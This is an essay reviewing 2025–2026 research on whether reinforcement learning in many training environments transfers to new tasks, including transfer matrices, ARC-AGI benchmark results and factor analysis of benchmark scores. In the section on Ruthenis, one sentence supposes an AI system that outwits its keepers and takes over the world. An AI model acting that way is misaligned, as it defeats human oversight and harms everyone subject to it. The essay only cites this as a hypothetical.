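Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TRON*, describe 520 programs that set visual problems and mark the answers. One of them sets problems about angles:

1. The program picks two angles of a triangle at random, such as 55° and 70°.
2. It subtracts them from 180° to get the third angle, 55°.
3. It draws the triangle with the two known angles labelled and an x in the third corner.
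4. It asks the model for x and gives a reward if the answer is 55.

Each program is a very simple environment. Other environments require a series of actions. In a simulated online shop, for example, the model has to search, read the results and choose a product, and its reward depends on what it buys.

In GRPO, a common training method, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer is then 0.75 above the average, and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, which most versions also rescale. Nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy, so it can find methods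 that no person demonstrated.

If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that succeeds half the time gives both right and wrong answers on more than 99 per cent of questions, but one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time does so on only about 8 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each environment ten levels of difficulty, and training moves up a level once the model gets enough answers right. The hardest angle problems, for example, take four steps of deduction.

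A fixed collection of questions has no such levels, and newer models may have seen the questions in pretraining. An environment can keep producing new questions. But the angle program teaches only a narrow skill, so developers who want a broadly skilled model need many environments. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists collections of 24 to 400 text environments and introduces 179 visual ones. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,483 descriptions of software tools and skills. Some companies also sell environments. At one of them, Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model, according to the writer Tom Reed in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026).

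If training helps a model only in the environments it was trained on, developers will have to keep building environments for every new skill. They would need far fewer if the training also helped elsewhere.

### How to read a transfer matrix

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this for two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 in five environments. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI.

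The researchers trained a separate copy of the model in each environment and tested every copy in all five. This transfer matrix shows the average scores, out of 100, for the model with 7 billion weights. Each row is a copy and each column is a test.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
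| WebShop | **86.50** | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | **92.00** | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | **88.79** |

The bold figures are for copies tested where they trained. The difference between any other figure and the top of its column measures transfer. For example, practice at finding answers in SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.48 points, from 28.59 to 47.07. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the copy trained in SearchQA searched for the important details.

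On average, the copies gained 41.5 points in the environment they trained in and 3.44 points in the others. For the model with 3 billion weights, the gains were 50.7 and 3.32 points. Training in one environment therefore helped in the others, but less than a tenth as much.

The small average also combines very different results, so how much a skill appears to transfer depends heavily on the test environment. Training in other environments raised BabyAI scores by 10.6 points on average, which accounts for about 60 per cent of the 7-billion-weight model's net gain outside its training environments. The average change was close to zero on SearchQA and −1.4 points on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI requires little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent no clue what to try instead.

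The largest drop was on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

Training transferred much better to harder tasks in the same environment than to new environments. When the researchers trained the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. This fits Zhang and colleagues' claim that adding tasks improves agents within one set of rules.

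A single model can also learn several environments without forgetting much. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 86.32 on WebShop and 82.50 on TextCraft, about the same as separate copies trained in each. But adding an environment could reduce transfer to environments the model hadn't trained in. The copy trained in TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, and further training in BabyAI cut that to 23.0. Transfer also depended on the order of training. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order.

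### Broad and narrow practice

Meng and colleagues argue that how well training transfers depends on the breadth of the task category: training on broad categories transfers widely, while training on narrow ones can do harm. They trained each model on one of six categories of visual puzzle, leaving out two environments from each category, and then tested every model on the left-out environments from all six.

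Meng and colleagues scored each category by adding up the improvements that training on it produced. Cognition, which includes mental rotation and completing patterns, came first, and Geometry came last. Geometry training also lowered scores in three other categories, by up to 3.4 points. They suggest that many geometry problems ask for a single number that the model can read off the picture, so practising them teaches little useful elsewhere.

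However, their score includes improvement in the training category itself, which is not transfer between categories. The last column below leaves it out.

| Training category | Environments in category | Total improvement | Improvement in the other five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 21 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| Graphs | 23 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Puzzles | 23 | 28.6 | 21.7 |
| Logic | 17 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
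| Cognition | 10 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Geometry | 8 | 17.1 | 10.5 |

Cognition drops from first to fifth, while Geometry stays last. The three categories with the most environments now come first and the two with the fewest come last, so the number of environments explains the results at least as well as the breadth of the skills. Six categories are too few to tell which of the two matters.

When models trained on one category and were tested on another, about three-quarters of the improvement was on the Cognition and Logic tests, whichever category they had trained on. Training on Puzzles improved Logic scores slightly more than training on Logic did. Some of what the models learned may have been useful for any of the tests, such as how to give answers in the required form.

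Transfer was more erratic between games that take many moves. Training on FrozenLake, where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, raised the score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7. It also helped with Minesweeper and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but lowered the score on the number game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5.

Yang and colleagues tested transfer on ten benchmarks created by other researchers, on subjects including charts, mathematics and visual puzzles. Training on all 520 environments raised the mean score by 2.5 to 3.1 points in three models with 4 to 7 billion weights. They also trained specialist versions of the smallest model, one on each category of environment.

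| Training | Environments | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 520 | +2.62 |
| Diagrams | 144 | +1.98 |
| Mathematics | 131 | +1.83 |
| Counting | 30 | +1.37 |
| Spatial | 111 | +1.23 |
| Patterns and logic | 104 | +0.15 |

Variety helped, but a single category provided three-quarters of the benefit. The number of environments was a poor guide to the benefit here, since 30 counting environments helped more than 104 pattern and logic environments.

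The specialist whose training pictures looked most like a benchmark's did best on only one of the ten benchmarks. The mathematics specialist fell below the original model on MathVerse, a test of geometry problems, but improved by 20 points on mazes. The spatial specialist, which had practised finding paths, improved by 16.7 points on the same mazes. The scores fit a test of only 30 mazes, so the difference between the two specialists may be a single maze. Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends more on the operations a task requires, such as reasoning in several steps, than on how the task looks. Their explanation resembles the idea of shared subproblems, but it is hard to test because they identified many of the shared operations after seeing the results. They recommend making the training environments as varied as possible, because developers can't tell in advance which operations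 a future task will require.

### Thirty environments against two hundred

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* that adding environments can also hurt performance. They trained models on larger and larger subsets of 200 visual environments while keeping the total computation the same. Scores rose and fell instead of improving steadily.

One cause is conflict between the updates from different environments. The researchers made two versions of the same environments, one with pictures and one with text descriptions. For each version, they compared a single model trained on all the environments with separate models trained on one environment each. With text, the single model averaged 69.5 and the separate models averaged 70.4. With pictures, the gap was much wider, at 43.2 against 48.4. The tasks followed the same rules in both versions, so the rules alone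 can't explain the conflict.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a better set. They had a language model divide recorded attempts at each environment into abilities, such as "identifying the target position", which produced a list of 72 core abilities. Starting from nothing, their method repeatedly adds the environment with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1 \times \text{new abilities} - \lambda_2 \times \text{similarity} - \lambda_3 \times \text{conflict}$$

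Similarity measures how closely the environment's abilities match those of an environment already in the set, and conflict measures how strongly the two environments' gradients oppose each other. The three λs are the terms' weights. The method had covered every core ability after 30 environments.

The table gives scores in environments that were not used for training. Some take a single answer and others take many steps.

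| Training environments | 4 billion weights: single answer | 4 billion: many steps | 8 billion weights: single answer | 8 billion: many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 drawn at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

With the same total computation, a model can practise nearly seven times as much in each of 30 environments as in each of 200. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have trained too little in some environments. But the 30 random environments had the same advantage and did not clearly beat the full pool, so the choice of environments must also matter. Checking for conflict was especially important, because without it the smaller model's improvement over the original in unseen environments fell from 40.3 to 2.8 per cent.

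Training on the chosen puzzles and games helped mostly with other puzzles and games, and much less with general tests. On three standard benchmarks of questions about images, it raised the average score by about 1 per cent for the smaller model and 0.2 per cent for the larger.

### New combinations and new software

Real work often involves several services. Someone planning a trip may need to know when a flight lands and where the hotel is before booking a restaurant. *CrossEnv* creates such tasks by linking environments that deal with the same kinds of thing, such as people or cities, and making their records agree. Yu and colleagues trained models on 2,954 tasks, starting with one environment at a time and working up to several together.

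The researchers then tested the models on pairs of environments that had never appeared together in training, though the models had trained on each one. Compared with the original model, the model with 8 billion weights completed 16 percentage points more tasks on these new pairs and 28 points more on familiar pairs. With 4 billion weights, the gains were 24 and 30 points. Language models can therefore apply much of what they learn to new combinations of familiar parts, as the XLand agent did in hide and seek.

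The larger model also improved on outside tests. Its score rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on a test of planning purchases, and from 14.4 to 23.6 on a test of general assistant work. These scores are still low. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 70.0 on the planning test. Training the same starting model on single environments helped less. Another group of models was trained on tasks that took up to 14 tool calls. After training, the models with 4 and 8 billion weights got more of the steps right on tasks that took 24 to 28 calls. Yu and colleagues say that these results don't establish that the models can reliably complete tasks in entirely new services.

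The software around a model can change even when the task stays the same. This software, called a harness, gives the model its tools, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, trained two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in a simple harness called ZeroClaw and the other in three harnesses. Both copies first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each copy completed on a single attempt.

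| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two unfamiliar harnesses, so much of what the model learned was apparently specific to ZeroClaw. Training in all three harnesses also gave the best result in ZeroClaw itself. The experiment had no fourth harness, so it did not test whether training in three harnesses helps more in an unfamiliar harness than training in one.

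### From mathematics to other fields

Mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, so researchers have used mathematics to test whether training in one field helps in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that improved at mathematics did not make similar gains in other fields.

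Huan and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers word by word. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other fields, while supervised fine-tuning often made the model worse in those fields.

Tianzhe Chu and colleagues had found a similar contrast when they changed the rules of a task (*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, 2025). In one experiment, a model was trained to follow a route using compass directions and then tested on using "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under the new rules from about 81 to 92 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to about 1 per cent. Xi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning tends to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining because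 it does not fit the model directly to target answers.

Pretraining may also determine which fields benefit. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six fields (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025). Models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when trained on other fields, but they made substantial gains in logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only when trained on those fields. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, in which mathematics, code and science are common and the other three fields are not. If they are right, some apparent transfer is reinforcement learning making better use of knowledge the model already had, and we should expect less of it in fields that people rarely write about.

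### Would larger models transfer more?

Most of these results come from small models, and they may not hold for the strongest ones. The studies of five environments, of visual puzzles and of linked services all used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. The model in the harness experiment has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at a time.

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, GLM 4.6, which has 357 billion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. They work for Surge AI, which made the environment. It simulates customer support at a shop selling computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and the like. To decide whether a customer can have a refund, for example, the model may need to check the order, the warranty and the shop's policy. Experts wrote a list of criteria for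 each task, and another language model judged how many each answer met.

After training on 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6 completed 36.76 per cent of 150 new tasks from the same shop, up from 25.37 per cent. Its scores on three outside tests of software tool use also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The average outside gain was more than half the gain in the shop, a far higher proportion than in Xi and colleagues' experiment.

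We can't attribute the difference to size alone. The largest gain outside the training environment was on a test of retail customer service, which is close to the training tasks, and all three tests involved software tools. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their environment, but we can't tell from one environment which of its features mattered.

In experiments with instruction tuning, AdA and small regression tasks, larger networks gained more from varied tasks but could also memorise more of them, so these experiments don't settle whether size helps. Researchers could test this by measuring the same transfer matrix for several sizes of one model, up to the largest.

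### Can coding lead to everything else?

AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, partly because they expect progress there to bring progress everywhere. Practice at coding might directly make a model better at medicine or management, or automated AI researchers might invent training methods that produce those skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario Reed cites, predicts that fully automated coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

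Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. This is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning in many environments leads directly to general ability. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought current models were like a more extreme version of the first. He also suggested that developers choose training environments with particular tests in mind, which would help explain why models with excellent scores still make strange mistakes in ordinary use.

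Reed also doubts the indirect route. In May 2026 he argued that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work the necessary data do not exist. Programmers leave a record of their work in code, but negotiators leave mostly descriptions and advice. He compared learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. In his view, a more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't help without data to learn from, and simulation wouldn't help enough because nobody can simulate what customers want before their choices reveal it. Reed therefore expects broad superhuman ability to require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

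One reply is that automated researchers could build a system that learns quickly on the job, as people do. Reed answers that they would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning algorithm was best. This seems too strong, because researchers can test a learning algorithm on problems they kept out of its development, as Kirsch and colleagues did with new kinds of image. But an algorithm that succeeded on the available problems could still fail at running a company.

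His comparison with chess commentary also makes descriptions seem less useful than they are. SIMA 2 could do many Minecraft tasks without having played the game, by combining Gemini's knowledge with practice in other games.

Researchers at AI companies were also divided in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 episode of Patel's podcast. Patel asked what technical obstacle could still prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, suggested that AI could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, while a gap persists between those and the real world. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought such a gap was a plausible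 obstacle. He said each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weaker areas and its poor judgement of its own work still hold it back. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the answer depended on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

The experiments give some support to both sides on the direct route. Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning would bring more than piecemeal progress. Models trained on mathematics got better at mazes, and models trained in one shop got better at using other tools, which is evidence of more than piecemeal progress. But these gains were modest, and the training and test tasks had operations or tools in common. None of these experiments found that practice at coding produces skill at negotiation or management.

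Coding skill may matter more for the indirect route, because AI can now build environments as well as train in them. CrossEnv used a coding agent to write missing tools, and OpenForge used agents to propose tasks, build the environments and write the programs that mark the answers. This could greatly shorten the week of engineering that Reed describes. The environments would still need a reliable way to mark answers, which is hard to get even in coding. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing real programs.

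## Can outside tests tell a general system from a widely trained one?

If developers keep building environments for one skill after another, a model may eventually do well on every test people think to give it. A model that can learn anything would get the same scores. The two would differ only on tasks unlike anything in training. Outsiders rarely know what a model trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks those are.

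### Ruthenis's grey area

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, but that outsiders can hardly tell which until the system is superintelligent. For Ruthenis, the clear cases are a system that produces only gibberish, which lacks general intelligence, and one that has outwitted its keepers and taken over the world, which has it. Ruthenis placed the language models of the time between these extremes, where it is hard to tell.

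In one of the essay's examples, a language model is told that a nonsense word equals −1 and correctly calculates that 3 plus the word equals 2. The model already has a procedure for variables and only has to fill in a name and a value. Ruthenis suggested that language models do everything this way, using a tree of procedures that ranges from simple sums to general mathematical reasoning. Such a model could handle almost any request without being able to create a procedure of its own. Winning a new game wouldn't rule out this weakness, because a mixture of strategies from two similar games in the training data might be enough. Inventing a new field of science would show that a model can create procedures, but most people would fail that test too.

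In small networks, outside tests can tell a general system from a widely trained one. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, only the networks that had learned a general procedure got better at new tasks. The researchers could tell the networks apart without looking inside them because they had created every training task themselves and knew which test tasks were new. Outsiders have no comparable record of what a commercial language model was trained on.

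A test can also be useful without being decisive. Suppose a general system would win an unfamiliar game 90 per cent of the time and a widely trained one 60 per cent of the time. Each win multiplies the odds that the system being tested is general by 1.5, and ten wins multiply them by about 58. But if the widely trained system had practised on hundreds of games of the same type, it would also win 90 per cent of the time, and wins would not help us distinguish the two.

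The problem may be easier if general capability comes in degrees, rather than being all or nothing as Ruthenis believes. There would then be no threshold to detect, and a test would only have to measure how far from its training a system can still succeed.

### Puzzles that developers could prepare for

Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt at a test that nobody can prepare for. In the first version, released in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

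The language model GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored only 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI later told ARC Prize that this version had been trained on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The scored puzzles were private, but the training data included others in the same format.

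ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, used the same format with harder puzzles, which took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. By September 2026, GPT-6 was scoring 95 per cent.

Chollet and his colleagues question such scores because a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles would be very different from those in training. They believe something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose, although they can't measure how much it helped. As evidence, they cite Google's Gemini 3. Its prompt contained only grids of numbers, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

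This shows that Gemini 3 had encountered ARC-AGI data, but not that Google trained it on millions of imitations. The puzzles and their colours have been on the web since 2019, so the model could have encountered them there.

A good score doesn't require a broadly capable system either. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, reached 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights. It starts each puzzle from random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and solves 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Learning from so little experience counts towards intelligence under Chollet's definition, but CompressARC does it only within one kind of puzzle.

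### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

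The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check this, they asked whether one program could play two games and be at most half the combined length of a separate program for each. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The public set has 25 games. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

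The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. By that standard, it reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person might not solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level that an agent completes, it earns

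$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions it took and $h$ is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25 per cent of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that clears only the first level, in three times the human number of actions, scores 0.7 per cent for the game. A score below 1 per cent can therefore include some success.

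Four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models released soon afterwards, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. The models often identified what a key did but not how to use it to win. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

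We would expect these failures from Ruthenis's tree of known procedures, in which a model can only fit a new problem into an old form. They also show that recordings of play can be more informative than scores, because the first level looked like a success from its score alone.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in six months

Scores rose quickly in the summer of 2026. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

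| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns of scores come from harnesses that differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, only the model's reply carries over to the next move, not the longer reasoning behind it. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long.

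OpenAI had drawn attention to this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, whereas no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3 per cent, but this was on the easier public games, so it isn't comparable with the official 7.8 per cent. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies could be unfair, but was acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

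Memory seems to explain nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures. Under the standard harness, its score varied from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When the testers kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level.

The second harness allows a fairer comparison between a model and people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking. It also adds no knowledge of the games, whereas some earlier harnesses contained strategies that researchers had worked out from particular games. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. ARC Prize still publishes the standard score because it treats every company's model alike, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone.

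Better memory can't explain the whole rise since March, because under the standard harness GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. It condensed each game into a private shorthand of objects, coordinates and planned moves. In one game, its notes listed which coloured mechanisms to extend or shorten, and in what order.

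This rules out blind trial and error, but it is weaker evidence of efficient learning than it seems, partly because only moves count and a model can reason for thousands of words between them. The participants also received a $5 bonus for each game they solved but no bonus for using few moves, so some of their extra clicks may reflect haste rather than slow learning.

A more basic limitation is that counting actions measures only the experience a model gains during the test, while Chollet's definition also accounts for built-in knowledge and earlier training. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games and a model that learns unusually fast would both need few actions in a new game.

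### Did developers train on similar games?

No evidence like Gemini 3's colour code has emerged for ARC-AGI-3, and developers don't publish full lists of their training environments. The existing evidence is consistent with either a general system or a widely trained one.

Developers had the opportunity to train on similar games, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Games are easy to generate and to score automatically, so the method that Chollet and colleagues suspect was used for puzzles would work for games too. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 95 per cent within about ten weeks. That could mean that all three companies trained on such games, or that all three reached a similar level of general capability. Five AI companies sponsor the development of ARC-AGI-3, but an academic panel audits ARC Prize's testing.

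The private games offer some protection, though the 55 used to test commercial models pass through the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. Another 55 stay offline for a public competition, in which entrants' systems run without internet access. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56 per cent, so a system can do well without having seen the games.

The competition also shows how much human design can contribute to a score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with an open model that runs on one graphics card once compressed. Its agents test a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The test games did not change the model's weights. But a person who knew the format chose this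 method for the agents, and an agent with general capability would have to find such a method on its own.

Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), whose system scored 16.53 in the competition, concludes that the main obstacle is perceiving the grid rather than planning. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued the reverse, because Opus 4.6 could play some games almost perfectly when given the right strategy and the same input. Both may be right about different games. If perception is a large part of the difficulty, practice at reading grids would raise scores without making a model better at learning.

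A test in a new format can at least separate models that score about the same on an old one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent, but on the game-based ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4 and 2.6 per cent. Some of that gap may come from differences in harness. The rest could come from Sonnet's greater general capability or from more practice at games.

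### One factor behind many scores

Instead of looking for a single perfect test, researchers can examine how scores on many tests vary together. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and coding, one underlying number may predict most of their scores. Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis look for such numbers. If every pair among $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

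$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With ten tests and correlations of 0.8, the share is 82 per cent.

Real scores look much like this. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80 per cent of the variation between language models on a set of standard tests, and that three together explained about 97 per cent (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar dominant factor in a larger and more recent set of tests (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, 2025). His second factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

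The first factor is not a reliable measure of general capability, as the invented models below show. None of them can transfer anything from one subject to another, and each score depends only on practice in the subject tested.

| Model | Units of practice in each subject | Mathematics | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
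| D | 4 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

A single factor might explain the variation in these scores only because developers who could afford more training in one subject also bought more in the others. Ruan and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since the main component of the scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation within each family of models. Burnham also asked whether skills generalise or developers are improving every skill at once, and the correlations can't show which is true.

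A common factor among language models describes only how they differ from one another, just as the common factor among people can't explain the gap between people and chimpanzees. It can't reveal an ability that all the models lack, because scores don't vary on a test that every model fails. In March 2026, all the leading models scored within half a percentage point of each other on ARC-AGI-3. Adding that test to the analysis would have changed almost nothing, even though the test showed the largest gap between those models and people.

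These methods would be more useful for comparing models that had the same amount of training but different mixtures of subjects. If extra training in law raised chemistry scores, the common factor would reflect transfer as well as the developer's budget.

### New answers in a familiar field

In 2023, Ruthenis cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence that they only produced variations on what people already knew. That evidence no longer holds. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Faisal also reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis,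 which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

These systems can't have memorised the proofs, because the proofs did not exist. There is some dispute over how new one of the methods was. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its approach to Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But even with a promising approach, solving a problem like this is far beyond most mathematicians.

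The results are weaker evidence of ability in new fields. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI can reliably automate a field if its training data cover the field well and the answers can be checked. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well because it has an enormous written record and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Developers can therefore train models on as many problems as they can generate. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. A search on that scale is possible only where the agents can check which attempts have failed.

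An open mathematical problem can be extremely difficult and still be of a familiar kind. In Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' terms, solving one shows that a system has very high capability in mathematics, but gives little evidence of how evenly its abilities extend to other fields. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in the same month scored 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public finish in minutes. Its memory limits partly explain that score, but even when its reasoning was kept, it scored only 38.3 per cent on the easier games.

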